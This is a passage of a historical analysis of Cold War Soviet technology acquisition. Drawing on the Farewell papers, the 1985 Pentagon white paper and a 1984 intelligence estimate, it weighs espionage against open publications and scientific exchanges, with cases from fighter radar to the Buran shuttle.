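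By 1975, Directorate T had at least 77 agents and 42 "trusted contacts" in American companies and laboratories, including defence contractors, according to Oleson, who cites the historian Derek Leebaert. The total of 119 is a plausible match for the 100 or more leads in Vetrov's papers, although the dates differ and Vetrov's leads also covered other countries. If the figures are roughly right, Line X depended on a fairly small number of well-placed people. The secret paper that the CIA completed on 23 February 1982 describes a single agent, at the overseas subsidiary of an American firm, who over five years passed on embargoed equipment worth almost $25 million and tens of thousands of pages of technical documents.

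The KGB also relied heavily on its allies. Weiss wrote that the East European services gave extensive support, and the CIA's secret paper described them as generously paid. The 1987 panel's figure of 60 to 70 percent includes their work. Much of what these statistics count as Soviet espionage may therefore have come through the Polish, Czechoslovak or East German services first, and the combined figure doesn't show how much Line X achieved on its own.

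### What Line X officers actually did

Line X was a covert organisation, but many of its methods were open or legal. Weiss collected examples from the 1970s, before anyone in Washington had seen Vetrov's papers. In a Soviet agricultural delegation of about 100 people, roughly a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The leading figures of the Soviet computer and electronics industry got visas to visit a maker of liquid-crystal watches on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object. The late request was legal, and Weiss believed Line X had studied the American regulations to find the gap.

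A French official who studied Vetrov's papers drew a similar conclusion. *How the Secrets Moved East*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes his complaint that the West was paying for two military budgets, its own and its adversary's. He found it "more absurd" that Soviet spies were getting the information largely from open sources. His access to the files makes the remark important, but the quotation includes no count, and by "open" he may have meant unguarded as well as published. The article adds that the Soviets copied some weapons technology before Western governments had classified it.

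Other evidence supports him in part. Christopher Andrew (1987), in *Molehunt*, wrote that the KGB probably spent more time reading newspapers than running agents. He imagined an officer in Washington working through the main newspapers, *Aviation Week* and the trade press before lunch. The CIA's secret paper of February 1982 mentions a recent defector from an East European intelligence service. That service invited American professors to teach at its country's universities so that it could pick out those worth recruiting. It had some successes, but the defector reported that it did not often need to recruit American scientists because they were so talkative.

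That remark suggests that conversations with scientists supplied some of what the intelligence services took credit for, and that espionage and open scientific communication are hard to separate. But the Corson panel had found no significant loss through this kind of scientific talk, and one defector's impression doesn't establish one.

### The deception operation

The list of items Line X still wanted gave the United States a way to interfere with the programme. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that American intelligence supply altered versions that would pass inspection and fail later. By Weiss's account, the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI did so. The CIA's project leader compared the Farewell material with export licence applications and other intelligence to find places where altered goods could enter the KGB's supply, and American companies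 helped prepare them. Weiss wrote that doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

Weiss helped start this operation and described it in the CIA's own journal, so its existence is reasonably well documented. Its results are less well documented, since the evidence for them comes mostly from people who were proud of the operation.

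The evidence for the Siberian explosion is weaker. William Safire, who had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon White House, wrote in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004) that CIA computer sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Oleson repeats the story as fact and includes pipeline control software among the altered goods. But Weiss celebrated the operation's success in a 1996 article that mentioned turbines and no explosion. Secrecy rules may have kept him from telling everything, but a claim of an explosion that size needs better evidence than a column published more than twenty years after the operation began.

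The sabotage operation could work only if Line X was getting much of its hardware through commercial intermediaries, because that was where Americans could substitute one chip for another. Oleson, again citing Leebaert, writes that the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept one of the company's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam after technicians had modified it to fail. This is a case of diversion, even though the KGB would have recorded it as its own success. If doctored chips really got into military equipment, Soviet factories were using Western parts directly as well as studying samples.

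Weiss expected the plan to work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything that Line X delivered. Covert buyers were vulnerable to this because they couldn't ask the manufacturer why a part had failed. The operation also makes the VPK's statistics harder to interpret, since some requirements it marked as satisfied from 1982 onwards may have been met with technology the CIA supplied.

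### Did the 1982 estimates already rest on Farewell?

Any agreement between the Farewell papers and what Admiral Inman and the Corson panel said in 1982 is weaker confirmation if the papers had already shaped those statements, because some of the same evidence would be counted twice.

The dates do not settle whether Inman's 70 percent figure drew on the Farewell papers. The agencies' six-month study behind his testimony began in March 1981, so it ended in about September. Mitterrand spoke to Reagan in July, and Weiss was reading the papers by October, so most of the study must have come from older sources. But when Inman gave the figure to the Senate in May 1982, the CIA had held the papers for at least half a year, and as its deputy director he would almost certainly have known what was in them.

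The CIA's secret paper of February 1982 never mentions Farewell. It quotes the East European defector and a Soviet economist who knew how Moscow allocated foreign currency for defence projects. A few of its details could have come from files like Vetrov's. For example, Soviet aircraft designers could apparently "order" documents on Western aircraft and receive them within months. The omission of Vetrov proves little, since officials would normally keep so sensitive a source out of a paper at that level of classification. It is perhaps more telling that the paper gives no percentage for its "overwhelming share" of covert and illegal acquisitions, which means its analysts either did not have the VPK's tallies or chose not to use them.

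A report's mention of the VPK doesn't show that it drew on the Farewell documents either. RAND's study for the Corson panel describes the commission as a powerful coordinating agency, and its preface says it synthesised past research because there was no time for new work. A secret NATO report of 1980–81, which appears to owe nothing to Vetrov, had already described Soviet-bloc officers using commercial cover. Italy had expelled two of them, one from a Soviet trade office and the other from a joint Soviet-Italian company, for gathering information on military electronics and nuclear technology. The report also said that the West's "open-mindedness" saved the Soviet bloc millions of dollars a year. Western services could have reached their general view of the programme without the Farewell documents.

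The resemblance between the numbers is harder to dismiss, since Inman's 70 percent is very close to the share of satisfied requirements that the VPK's own report credited to the intelligence services. The CIA text that gives 70 percent for the late 1970s also gives totals of samples and documents, the kinds of items the VPK counted. The figure was also circulating before the 1985 white paper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* applied it to the "most significant" military-related items, including unclassified computers and lasers. Probably either the number came from Vetrov's documents or analysts adjusted an earlier estimate to agree with them, though this is not proven. It is safest to treat all these 70 percent figures as one piece of evidence.

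The Corson panel, by contrast, seems not to have seen the VPK's reports when it made its finding about open science. The panel and its subpanel complained that they lacked data on what each channel contributed and on how well the Soviets used what they collected. The VPK's annual reports covered both, counting satisfied requirements by collector and research savings by ministry. Members who had read the reports might have distrusted the numbers, but they could hardly have written that there were none worth discussing. Briefers may still have passed on conclusions from the Farewell documents without naming the source.

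The Farewell papers are therefore a fairly independent check on what the panel wrote about scientists, but a doubtful check on Inman's 70 percent figure. They could have contradicted the panel by showing that a large share of important acquisitions came from universities and academic visitors.

### Reading that left no entry

The papers are much less useful for testing the panel's view of publications. Weapons designers searched the open literature before they asked for anything, so the requirements the VPK listed were usually for things they had not found there. If an engineer found the answer in an American journal in the institute's library, nobody had to file a request, assign a collector or report a success. The journal might have saved a year's work without appearing in any document that Vetrov could photograph.

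Some open material did get into the system. An officer who sent home a conference volume to fulfil a requirement could expect credit for it, and large batches of unclassified reports may have counted too. According to the CIA's secret paper, the Soviets had recently legally bought tens of thousands of unclassified American documents on weapons standards, guided missiles and space vehicles. That purchase would have added tens of thousands to the count of documents obtained if the VPK had assigned it to a collector, but nothing if an institute had ordered the documents for its library.

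Hanson's two categories have a similar gap. A published article does not count as negotiable in his sense, because its author makes no deal with the reader. It also does not fit well with espionage and copying, because the author meant strangers to read it.

The omission affects percentages more than totals. The VPK's figures may be a fair guide to how much the KGB obtained compared with the trade ministry, since both worked from the same lists and reported to the same office. But any share the Farewell papers give for open sources leaves out what Soviet scientists read for themselves, so it is probably too low as a share of everything the Soviet Union learned from the West. The size of the error is unknown. The Corson subpanel estimated that roughly 100,000 people sifted and circulated unclassified Western material, which suggests that the reading was extensive, though not that it did much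 for Soviet weapons.

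## How much came from spies, trade officials and academic visitors?

The fullest public count of Soviet acquisitions is the white paper that the Office of the Secretary of Defense released on 18 September 1985, and most of its figures probably came from Vetrov's documents. The CIA seems to have written much of it. Robert Gates, then in charge of the CIA's analysts, told an acquaintance that day that the paper did not identify the organisation behind it, but "you may find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, 1985). No comparable count followed. An expert panel wrote in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) that no further unclassified source could match Vetrov's documents.

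### Each collector's share

The white paper gives each collector's share of all the requirements that the VPK counted as fully met in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It also gives each collector's share of a much smaller group, the acquisitions that Soviet officials judged most significant for military research.

| Collector | Share of all requirements met | Share of the most significant | Significant requirements met, 1976–80 (estimate) |
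|---|---|---|---|
| KGB, GRU and East European services | 60–70% | about 90% | 160–315 |
| Ministry of Foreign Trade | about 15% | about 9% | 16–32 |
| GKNT, Academy of Sciences and GKES | about 20% | about 5% | 9–18 |

The last column is an estimate from the white paper's totals. Collectors fully met just over 3,500 requirements during the 1976–80 five-year plan, and Soviet officials put 5 to 10 percent of them, or roughly 175 to 350, in the most significant group. The GKNT and the other civilian collectors therefore supplied only two to four of these items a year. The trade ministry's 9 percent may refer to a slightly different group, because the white paper calls those requirements "most critical", the VPK's label for its most urgent requests.

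The shares can add up to more than 100 percent because two or more agencies sometimes helped to meet the same requirement. For example, the white paper lists four collectors for a high-accuracy measuring machine. Analysts arrived at the 90 percent by starting from 100 percent and subtracting the acquisitions in which no intelligence service took part. If a trade official bought a machine with some help from a KGB officer, the purchase still counted toward the intelligence services' total. The share that the services obtained by themselves must therefore be lower than 90 percent.

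It's also unclear what the percentages measure. The white paper describes the 60 to 70 percent as a share of requirements in one place and a share of "all materials collected" in another, and these could be very different. Collectors sent home about 100,000 documents a year and met, fully or partly, fewer than 1,200 requirements, an average of more than eighty documents for each. One requirement might have meant a single torpedo and another a shelf of reports. The shares show how often each collector completed an assignment, but not how much material it delivered.

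Even so, the most significant group made up a much larger share of the requirements met by the intelligence services (roughly 6 to 15 percent) than of those met by the GKNT, the Academy and the GKES (1 to 3 percent). Some of this difference comes from how the VPK divided the work. It considered Western defence contractors difficult targets and assigned them mainly to the intelligence services, while the civilian bodies did much of their collecting for industries outside defence. The table is therefore good evidence of which collectors served weapons designers best, but not of how useful open sources were.

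Of the intelligence services, the GRU probably did more for the arms industry than the KGB's better-known Line X. It met about ten times as many requirements as the KGB for the communications equipment industry, five times as many for the makers of missiles and of munitions, and twice as many for the nuclear and radar industries. The white paper attributes this to the GRU's scientific orientation, bolder methods, wider range of cover jobs and better understanding of what designers wanted. Vetrov's information about Line X may therefore have exposed the less productive of the two services.

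The East European services were also important. Together with the Soviet services, they probably sent Moscow about 10,000 technology-related classified documents a year, only a small percentage of which came from Soviet intelligence operations inside the United States. The white paper suggests that East European officers may have had more success than Soviet ones against the most valuable American defence targets.

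### How much was secret?

About 90 percent of the documents that the collectors obtained were unclassified. Of these, 10 to 20 percent were under some other control, such as a company's rules on proprietary information or a government's export regulations. Applied to 100,000 documents, the percentages give this breakdown:

| Status | Documents a year |
|---|---|
| Classified | about 10,000 |
| Unclassified, but under company, export or other government control | 9,000–18,000 |
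| Uncontrolled | 72,000–81,000 |

The first two rows add up to 19,000 to 28,000 documents. This agrees with the New York Times' *U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some Arms* (1985), which reported that about a fourth of the year's haul was secret or under export restrictions. The figure of 100,000 a year may be a little high for the late 1970s, since the white paper's total for 1976–80 is just over 400,000 documents, or about 80,000 a year. The larger number probably reflects growth in the early 1980s.

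By volume, then, at least seven in ten documents were available to anyone who asked. They included NASA reports and material officers found through public databases. The white paper's opening page describes "unclassified, classified, and proprietary documents" without giving the proportions. It first mentions that nine in ten were not classified in a passage on defence contractors, seventeen pages in.

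The proportions are very different among the acquisitions that mattered most to the Soviets. Western governments probably controlled about 70 percent of the documents and hardware in that group, through classification, embargo or export rules. (A poor scan of the white paper seems to read 76 percent. The clearer copy that Gates sent out has 70, and so does the 1987 report of the National Academies.)

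In the 1987 and 1991 reports, the figure covers everything acquired in the West and counts only items under export controls. The white paper's version covers only the most significant acquisitions and also counts classified material. Soviet officials chose which acquisitions were most significant, but the word "probably" suggests that American analysts worked out which of them were controlled. The broader version also conflicts with the document count, since three-quarters of the documents were under no control. It could be right for hardware, but the white paper's figure is better for the most significant items.

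If 70 percent of the most significant acquisitions were controlled, up to 30 percent may not have been. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 5 percent that the civilian scientific bodies collected, because it measures whether acquisitions were controlled, not who collected them. The intelligence services had a part in 90 percent of the significant acquisitions, so at most 10 percent came in without their help. If 30 percent were uncontrolled, intelligence officers must therefore have helped obtain at least two-thirds of those.

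Besides publications, the uncontrolled 30 percent could include equipment that any firm could legally export. It could also include company secrets, since a blueprint that a manufacturer kept in a safe might not have been under government control. The white paper gives no breakdown, so the share of the most significant acquisitions that came from open writing and talk could be anywhere from a few percent to something under 30. The Corson panel's "very little" is possible within that range, but so is a share well above the civilian collectors' 5 percent.

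Senior Western intelligence officials told the 1987 panel that espionage had done the most for Soviet military capability, followed by the diversion of unclassified but controlled goods, and then by uncontrolled technology. The panel accepted this ranking but asked the agencies to separate espionage, diversion and open acquisition more clearly in their reporting. The Corson panel had complained about much the same problem five years earlier. The 1987 panel also pointed out that export controls do little to stop spies, so successful espionage was no argument for tighter controls on dual-use goods. This weakens the argument the Pentagon wanted to base on the 90 percent figure, although the Soviet intelligence services were also deeply involved in diversion, which export controls can hinder.

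### Conferences and universities

The VPK's records contain direct evidence that open scientific meetings helped Soviet weapons research. In the late 1970s its lists named at least 35 conferences worldwide, on subjects from lasers to marine technology, as possible sources of data. The white paper describes seven of them in the order of importance Soviet evaluators gave them. It attributes the information collected at all seven to spy services, four to the KGB and three to the GRU.

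Material from scientific conferences went to particular projects. A radar conference provided improved circuit designs for satellite radars and for ground radars that detect targets beyond the horizon. The KGB brought back ideas for proximity fuzes, which detonate a munition when it comes near its target, from a meeting on millimetre-wave equipment. A symposium on solar energy helped with coatings for spacecraft solar cells. Soviet officials placed some of the conference data among their most significant acquisitions, so these papers and talks are part of the 90 percent attributed to the intelligence services.

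The Corson panel had found no identifiable Soviet weapon that benefited from the American research community. The conference entries are a partial exception, since they connect open meetings with work on radars and fuzes. But the speakers may not have been American, and the white paper describes contributions to research, which may never have been used in deployed weapons. The savings were also small. Soviet evaluators credited the listed conferences with saving millions of rubles, equivalent to about 100 man-years (a man-year is one person's work for a year), and most of that came from the top three. In the same period, the two ministries that saved the most claimed over 100,000 man-years. The conference entries confirm that open science could help, though the Soviets' own figures suggest it helped very little.

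There is plenty of evidence about what the Soviets wanted from universities, but much less about what they got. The number of American academic institutions named as sources in Soviet collection orders rose from about 20 in the late 1970s to more than 60 in the early 1980s. The VPK mostly requested applied technology and engineering. It named Carnegie-Mellon, Kentucky and Wisconsin, among others, for high-temperature alloys; Kansas, Ohio State and Penn State for hydraulic control systems that could be used in aircraft and the Soviet shuttle; and Denver and Princeton for work relevant to laser and particle-beam weapons. A count of VPK requirements would miss the GKNT's separate requests, which were mainly for basic research.

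This fits what the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote about Soviet weaknesses. Soviet scientists were strong in basic research and applied science, but the Soviet Union had difficulty turning laboratory devices into products that factories could make in quantity. It also fits the Corson panel's fear that universities might pass on manufacturing know-how. But growing Soviet interest in universities doesn't establish that losses grew, and some of that interest was in military work. MIT was the 71st-largest American defence contractor by dollar value in 1983, but ranked 13th among contractors by how often Soviet requests named them. A request for MIT's research might have been aimed at a defence project that was already under government security rules.

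The white paper compares the number of military research needs that the Soviets linked to certain universities with the number of visiting Soviet-bloc scientists who had related backgrounds. It finds a rough correlation, but its analysts acknowledged that they had little data showing that anyone had told particular visitors to collect for military projects. The two numbers would tend to rise together even if no visitor spied, because the best departments attract both foreign visitors and foreign intelligence agencies.

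The civilian collectors' 5 percent is also a poor measure of what academic visitors took home. In one table of more than thirty selected acquisitions, the white paper credits only two to the GKNT, the Academy and the GKES. Both are machines: a powerful vibrator that the Soviets used in work on sonar, and the measuring machine credited to four collectors. The "academic" share therefore includes some equipment, while the intelligence services' share includes conference papers. Because items were misclassified in both directions, the true figure for open scientific communication could be above or below 5 percent.

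James Phillips of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, used the white paper to argue against scientific exchanges. Phillips (1986) wrote in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* that the Soviets had used exchanges with the United States to obtain information on composite materials for missiles, sonar acoustics and lasers. The white paper lists the same subjects, but as acquisitions that the three civilian collectors made worldwide and by any overt means. It does not connect them to American exchanges.

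Phillips had better evidence from the records of the exchange programmes. He counted 36 Soviet participants over about a decade from ten institutes that trained weapons specialists or did military research, including 11 from the Moscow Institute of Engineering Physics. In 1979–80 a scientist from the Leningrad Shipbuilding Institute was at the University of Michigan studying craft that skim just above the water, which had long interested the Soviet military. S. A. Gubin had studied at the same university, and Frank Carlucci had already publicised Gubin's work on fuel-air explosives. Phillips cited a RAND analyst to argue that such visits gave the Soviets know-how they couldn't get from journals.

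That argument is strong, and counting documents can't refute it. But the numbers were modest. The board that ran this exchange brought 1,770 Soviets to the United States between 1958 and 1983, an average of about 70 a year, so 36 in a decade would be about one in twenty. Phillips called his survey cursory, and there may have been more. His evidence also covers only what the visitors studied. Air & Space Forces Magazine went further in Gubin's case and reported that Soviet development and testing of fuel-air weapons increased markedly after he went home, but that might have happened without his trip.

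Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who presented the white paper to reporters, called it a strong argument for admitting fewer Soviet visitors. According to the New York Times, he said that many visitors were collecting military technology while posing as trade representatives, scientists or journalists. The white paper supports his claim about trade representatives, but its numbers give much weaker support for his claim about scientists. The Pentagon deserves credit for printing the 5 percent figure and the caveat about the lack of data, since leaving them out would have made exchange students seem more threatening.

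### Fighter radar and William Bell

The clearest example of what the intelligence services obtained is a set of documents on the fire-control radar of the F-18, a new American fighter. Soviet engineers were developing "look-down/shoot-down" radars, which let a pilot find and attack aircraft flying below him despite radar echoes from the ground. The white paper describes the American documents as the technical basis for the Soviet version. Engineers took from them component design methods, mathematical routines for analysing radar signals, terrain-mapping functions and techniques for sharpening the image in real time.

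Soviet officials estimated that the documents had saved the aviation and radar industries five years and 35 million rubles. Papers on the F-18 and F-14 also prompted two long-term projects to design a new air-to-air missile, and they helped engineers draw up specifications for equipment to jam both American fighters. The jamming equipment may have mattered more than the money, because an air force that knows how an enemy's radar processes signals can prepare to defeat it. An estimate of savings on research would hardly reflect that benefit.

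The white paper credits both the KGB and the GRU with obtaining radar documents for the F-14, F-15 and F-18, but it doesn't explain how. The 1987 panel listed look-down/shoot-down radar among the significant losses that seemed to result from Soviet espionage. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that secret collection led to a specific piece of military equipment, which is the kind of link the Corson panel had wanted to see for every channel.

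William Bell's case is similar. Bell, the radar engineer who sold reports to a Polish intelligence officer, worked for Hughes Aircraft on advanced and experimental radars and on air-to-air and surface-to-air missiles. The Wall Street Journal's *Convicted Spy Gave Polish Agent Details of Stealth, B1 Bombers and F15* (1982) reported the CIA's disclosure that his material also covered two American bombers and the F-15 fighter. Bell received $110,000, far less than the tens of millions of rubles that the white paper estimates his reports saved the Soviets. It also estimates that the reports advanced Soviet technology by about five years, because designers could build on concepts already known to work.

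Bell's entry resembles the one for the F-18. Both concern fighter radar, with claimed savings of about five years and tens of millions of rubles. The white paper doesn't connect them, and Bell may have had nothing to do with the F-18 documents. But it would be unwise to add the two savings together, since the same Soviet radar programme could have produced both estimates.

The white paper lists four other agents inside or close to Western defence work. One was James Harper, an American electronics engineer who provided dozens of documents on missile defence and on ways of basing American missiles. He reached the missile defence files through the woman he later married, who had access to them at a California contractor. Another was the head of planning at the West German aircraft firm MBB, who spied for the KGB for seventeen years and passed on information about the Tornado fighter-bomber.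 Both Americans on the list, Bell and Harper, worked for Polish intelligence. Few exchange visitors could have matched any of these agents, who had years of access to unpublished designs and knew which ones were important.

### How reliable are the savings?

Most claims about how much the acquisitions were worth rely on the savings that Soviet ministries reported. For 1976–80, the ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs. The armour and aviation ministries reported the largest savings, almost half a billion rubles between them.

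Any saving of this kind is a guess. Someone had to estimate how long Soviet engineers would have taken to design a radar without the American documents, and nobody could check the answer. The ministries also had reasons to estimate high, since a ministry that had asked the VPK to spend 50,000 rubles on a report would find it awkward to admit that the report was useless. The KGB and GRU benefited from good evaluations, and the VPK had to justify a budget of half a billion rubles a year.

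The Office of the Secretary of Defense still thought the totals were conservative, for several reasons. The savings probably included salaries, bonuses and some testing, but not the cost of buildings and equipment. They covered only part of what the collectors acquired. The ministries also counted some recurring benefits only once. For example, American and other Western methods for making fibreglass air tanks for submarines saved 20 million rubles a year, but the total included only the first year's saving.

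Stephen Meyer, who directed a programme on Soviet strategy at MIT, also defended the documents. He told the New York Times that experts believed they were genuine, and that any bias should be towards understating how much came from the United States, because the commission's members ran the Soviet arms industry and were in effect admitting that they couldn't do their jobs without the Americans. This is a reasonable argument, but the same people wanted to keep receiving Western technology. The Soviet system also already expected them to compare their weapons with Western ones, so admitting a debt to the West may not have been very embarrassing. The omissions the Pentagon identified are a better reason to think the totals might be low, although they don't show whether the individual estimates were honest.

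The 1.4 billion rubles saved was also well below the programme's budget of half a billion a year, or 2.5 billion over five years. The programme probably didn't lose money, because the VPK set the budget aside for possible purchases and collectors met only about a third of the requirements each year. If they spent a third of the budget, the cost would have been about 800 million rubles. But the white paper doesn't publish actual spending, so we can't calculate the profit from its figures. For many projects, the time gained probably mattered more to the Soviets than the money saved.

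The conversions into dollars and labour add more uncertainty. The white paper values a ruble at about $2.80 when the VPK was buying Western goods and at about $1.60 when it was saving on research. Different rates can be justified, since a ruble might buy more in one market than another, but the 1987 panel cited an official American rate of only $1.47 for 1980. Grier (1985), in *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons*, quoted a congressional source who warned that the real dollar value might be much lower. Grier also mistook the annual purchasing budget for annual savings.

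The labour equivalents are inconsistent too. Half a billion rubles is supposed to represent more than 100,000 man-years, or less than 5,000 rubles each, but the conferences' "millions of rubles" represent only 100 man-years, which must be 20,000 rubles or more each. At the first rate, the conferences would have contributed at least 400 man-years. That's tiny beside the total, so the conclusion about conferences still holds, but the man-year figures are too inconsistent for close comparison.

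At the release, Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, emphasised the claim that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology. That was virtually every such project, but the benefits varied widely. Western material redirected about a hundred projects a year, led the Soviets to start several hundred new ones, and shortened or removed stages in more than a thousand. For the remaining several thousand, the majority, it "raised the technical levels", which could mean almost anything. Soviet rules also required designers to compare every major project with the best Western technology before approval and again during development, so the file on almost every project would have contained some Western documents, whether or not they made much difference to the weapon.

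The Pentagon had an obvious interest in how people read these figures. Grier reported that Perle and his allies had been fighting the Commerce Department over export controls for years, and the white paper treated both Soviet failures and Soviet successes as support for stronger controls. It took the two-thirds of requirements that went unmet each year as a sign that Western security measures were working, and the 15 percent annual growth in requirements as a sign that the Soviets depended on the West and were having more success. Both interpretations may be right, but requests could also go unmet because they were unrealistic, and lists can grow because nobody removes old entries.

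The release came a day before arms talks resumed in Geneva and two months before Reagan was to meet Gorbachev. Perle denied that officials had timed it to influence either, though he said they had discussed its effect on the summit before the White House approved it. The timing does not make the Soviet numbers false. The 1987 panel thought American controls had become too broad, but after examining the intelligence it cautiously accepted the VPK's counts as a remarkable record.

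The panel was much less willing to accept the Pentagon's calculations. The Defense Department had commissioned a separate study of how much technology transfer saved the Soviets and how much it cost the West to respond, and the National Academies found its methods and conclusions unconvincing. Other Pentagon studies estimated that the Soviet military would save between $500 million and $1 billion a year if it got the technology that export controls denied it, and that the United States would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the panel also questioned those estimates, and the Defense Department declined to supply the data behind them.

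## How much did open publications contribute?

Ten months before the Pentagon released its white paper, American intelligence agencies finished a Top Secret estimate of how the Soviet Union obtained space technology. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984), National Intelligence Estimate 11-1/7-84, called open publications the Soviets' "largest and most important source of US space technology". The most important of these were NASA documents and studies that NASA paid contractors to write. The agencies also estimated that well over half of what the Soviet intelligence services acquired in the aerospace field was unclassified.

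A National Intelligence Estimate is the best evidence against taking the Corson panel's finding to mean that openness had done the West very little harm. It gives the agreed view of the main American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Their board approved it on 21 November 1984, and an appeals panel declassified it on 1 November 2021, with many passages still blacked out.

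The secret estimate ranked open publications above every other source of American space technology. The public white paper's claim was weaker. The Space Review's *Theft, the sincerest form of flattery* quotes its statement that NASA documents and contractor studies were the Soviets' most important source of *unclassified* aerospace material, which leaves open whether stolen secrets mattered more. The two documents probably drew on much of the same evidence, so their agreement about NASA shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation.

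The agencies were advising on a plan to build a space station with Western Europe and Japan, and they worried mainly that the allies would fail to protect controlled American technology. If anything, their finding about publications weakened the case for that worry, because the Soviets didn't need a careless French or Japanese partner to get a report that anyone could order. The analysts therefore had little reason to exaggerate the role of open sources. But they were judging a field in which a civilian agency published a great deal, and their ranking may not hold for military technology such as fighter radar or torpedoes.

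### One by one and in bulk

The Director of Central Intelligence judged that, item for item, space technology the Soviets acquired clandestinely had affected their military programmes more directly and significantly than technology from other sources. But the Soviets acquired little this way, and the Director judged that other methods, such as open collection, had contributed more to the Soviet space effort as a whole through sheer volume.

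An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that in one year spies deliver 50 secret documents, and each saves Soviet engineers 20 weeks of work, or 1,000 weeks in total. In the same year collectors send home 10,000 public reports. Nine in ten are useless, but the other 1,000 save two weeks each, or 2,000 weeks in total. The average secret document saves a hundred times as much work as the average public report, but the public reports together save twice as much as the secret documents.

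The result depends on how many of the reports are useful. If only one in forty of the public reports helped, together they would save 500 weeks, half as many as the secret documents. The declassified text has no such numbers for the real programme, so the claim about volume depends on the analysts' general impression of the evidence.

Also, the comparison of single items covers military programmes, while the comparison of totals covers the whole space effort, including civilian work such as space medicine. Someone could therefore accept both and still believe that spies had done more for Soviet weapons than open publications had.

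A rough check using the VPK's records shows that the unclassified documents can't all have been useless. According to the copy of the white paper that Gates sent out, about 20 percent of the 100,000 documents collected each year, or 20,000, went into military research projects. Only about 10,000 of the 100,000 were classified, so even if Soviet engineers used every classified document, at least half of the documents they used must have been unclassified. Some of those were company property or under export control, however, and a document can be "used" without helping much.

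### Reports that anyone could order

According to the white paper, as quoted in The Space Review, the NASA material covered virtually every aspect of the space shuttle, including airframe designs, computer programs for analysing them, materials, flight computers and propulsion.

Much American government research reached the public through the National Technical Information Service (NTIS), a Commerce Department office whose job was to get technical reports to users quickly, including users abroad. S. A. Gubin seems to have ordered his documents on fuel-air explosives from NTIS. By 1984 its database held more than 80,000 documents related to space. NASA had written or sponsored about 13 percent of them, or roughly 10,000, so tighter rules at NASA alone would have left most of the documents on sale.

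Soviet users could search such collections through commercial online services. The index may have been nearly as useful as the reports. A designer who wanted test results for a heat-resistant coating could search by subject, see which contractor had done the work and order the report by number. Looking for the same report by leafing through journals might have taken weeks and still failed.

The evidence that Soviet engineers used NTIS is thin. American analysts had no specific examples, and assumed that with such easy access Moscow had taken what it needed. That is a sensible assumption, but easy access shows only that Soviet engineers could have used NTIS. The evidence is better for NASA's reports, which the Director of Central Intelligence believed had gone directly into Soviet projects, from the Soviet shuttle to space medicine. The analysts also rated the two countries about equal in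 life-support systems, partly because all of NASA's research on the subject was unclassified. But Soviet crews had spent a lot of time in orbit by then, and Soviet engineers must have learned much of what they knew from that experience.

### The shuttle documents

Reports on the space shuttle were the largest category of unclassified NASA material that the Soviets collected. According to the Director of Central Intelligence, they had extensive data on the American design by 1971, but the Central Institute of Aviation Engine Building showed little interest in it. In 1973, according to an intelligence source, the institute was translating many English-language documents on the shuttle orbiter. Much of this material was detailed technical data with many charts. Analysts inferred from the translations, and from construction at Soviet production plants, that the Soviet Union had decided in 1973–74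 to copy the American orbiter with some modifications.

Soviet records suggest that this date is about two years too early. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* traces the formal approval of the Soviet shuttle, Buran, to a decree of 17 February 1976, which stayed in the archives for almost thirty years. In June 1974 six Soviet research institutes had finished a joint study of the country's future space transport and concluded that a system like the American shuttle made little economic sense. Such a shuttle seems to have become central to Soviet plans only by the middle of 1975. In 1976 some designers were still refining the wingless craft they preferred, which would land with parachutes and retrorockets. *Energia*, a history of the rocket that launched Buran, dates the decision to 12 February 1976 and reports that it went against the views of the chief designers, who wanted smaller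 vehicles.

The American analysts seem to have had good evidence that Soviet engineers were reading about the shuttle, and to have wrongly concluded from it that the Soviets had decided to copy it. President Nixon approved the American programme in early 1972, and several Soviet institutes began studying it soon afterwards. An institute would have ordered the same translations whether it meant to copy the shuttle or only to find out what it was for.

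The decree does support them on the more important point, that Moscow wanted an equivalent of the American vehicle. The designers had not yet settled Buran's shape, but the decree required it to carry 30 tons into orbit and bring 20 back. Soviet analysts put the American figures at 29 and 14.

In June 1982, NASA released measurements of surface heating from the shuttle's second and third flights. The Director of Central Intelligence believed the Soviets had learned a lot from them about the orbiter's thermal protection, the tiles and other materials that keep it from burning up on re-entry. NASA estimated that the data could save the Soviet Union considerable time and the equivalent of $750 million in research and development, its highest estimate for any of its releases.

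That estimate is hard to believe as a measure of Soviet savings. Soviet ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs during 1976–80, or about $2.2 billion at the white paper's rate. That total covered only part of what the VPK's collectors brought in, but it still represented five years of collecting for twelve industries, and the estimate would make one release of heating data worth a third of it. NASA had needed to fly a shuttle to get the measurements, so it may have been counting the cost of producing them. The Soviets would not necessarily have spent that much to do without them.

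The data also arrived six years after the decree. By early 1983 the Soviets had a prototype orbiter that could ride on the back of an aircraft, so the data came too late to determine the vehicle's basic shape, though they could have helped engineers check its heat shield. The Soviets also kept running their own tests. National Geographic's *two prototype space shuttles in Russia* describes photographs from Australian reconnaissance aircraft that appeared in 1982 and showed Soviet ships recovering a small model spacecraft from the ocean.

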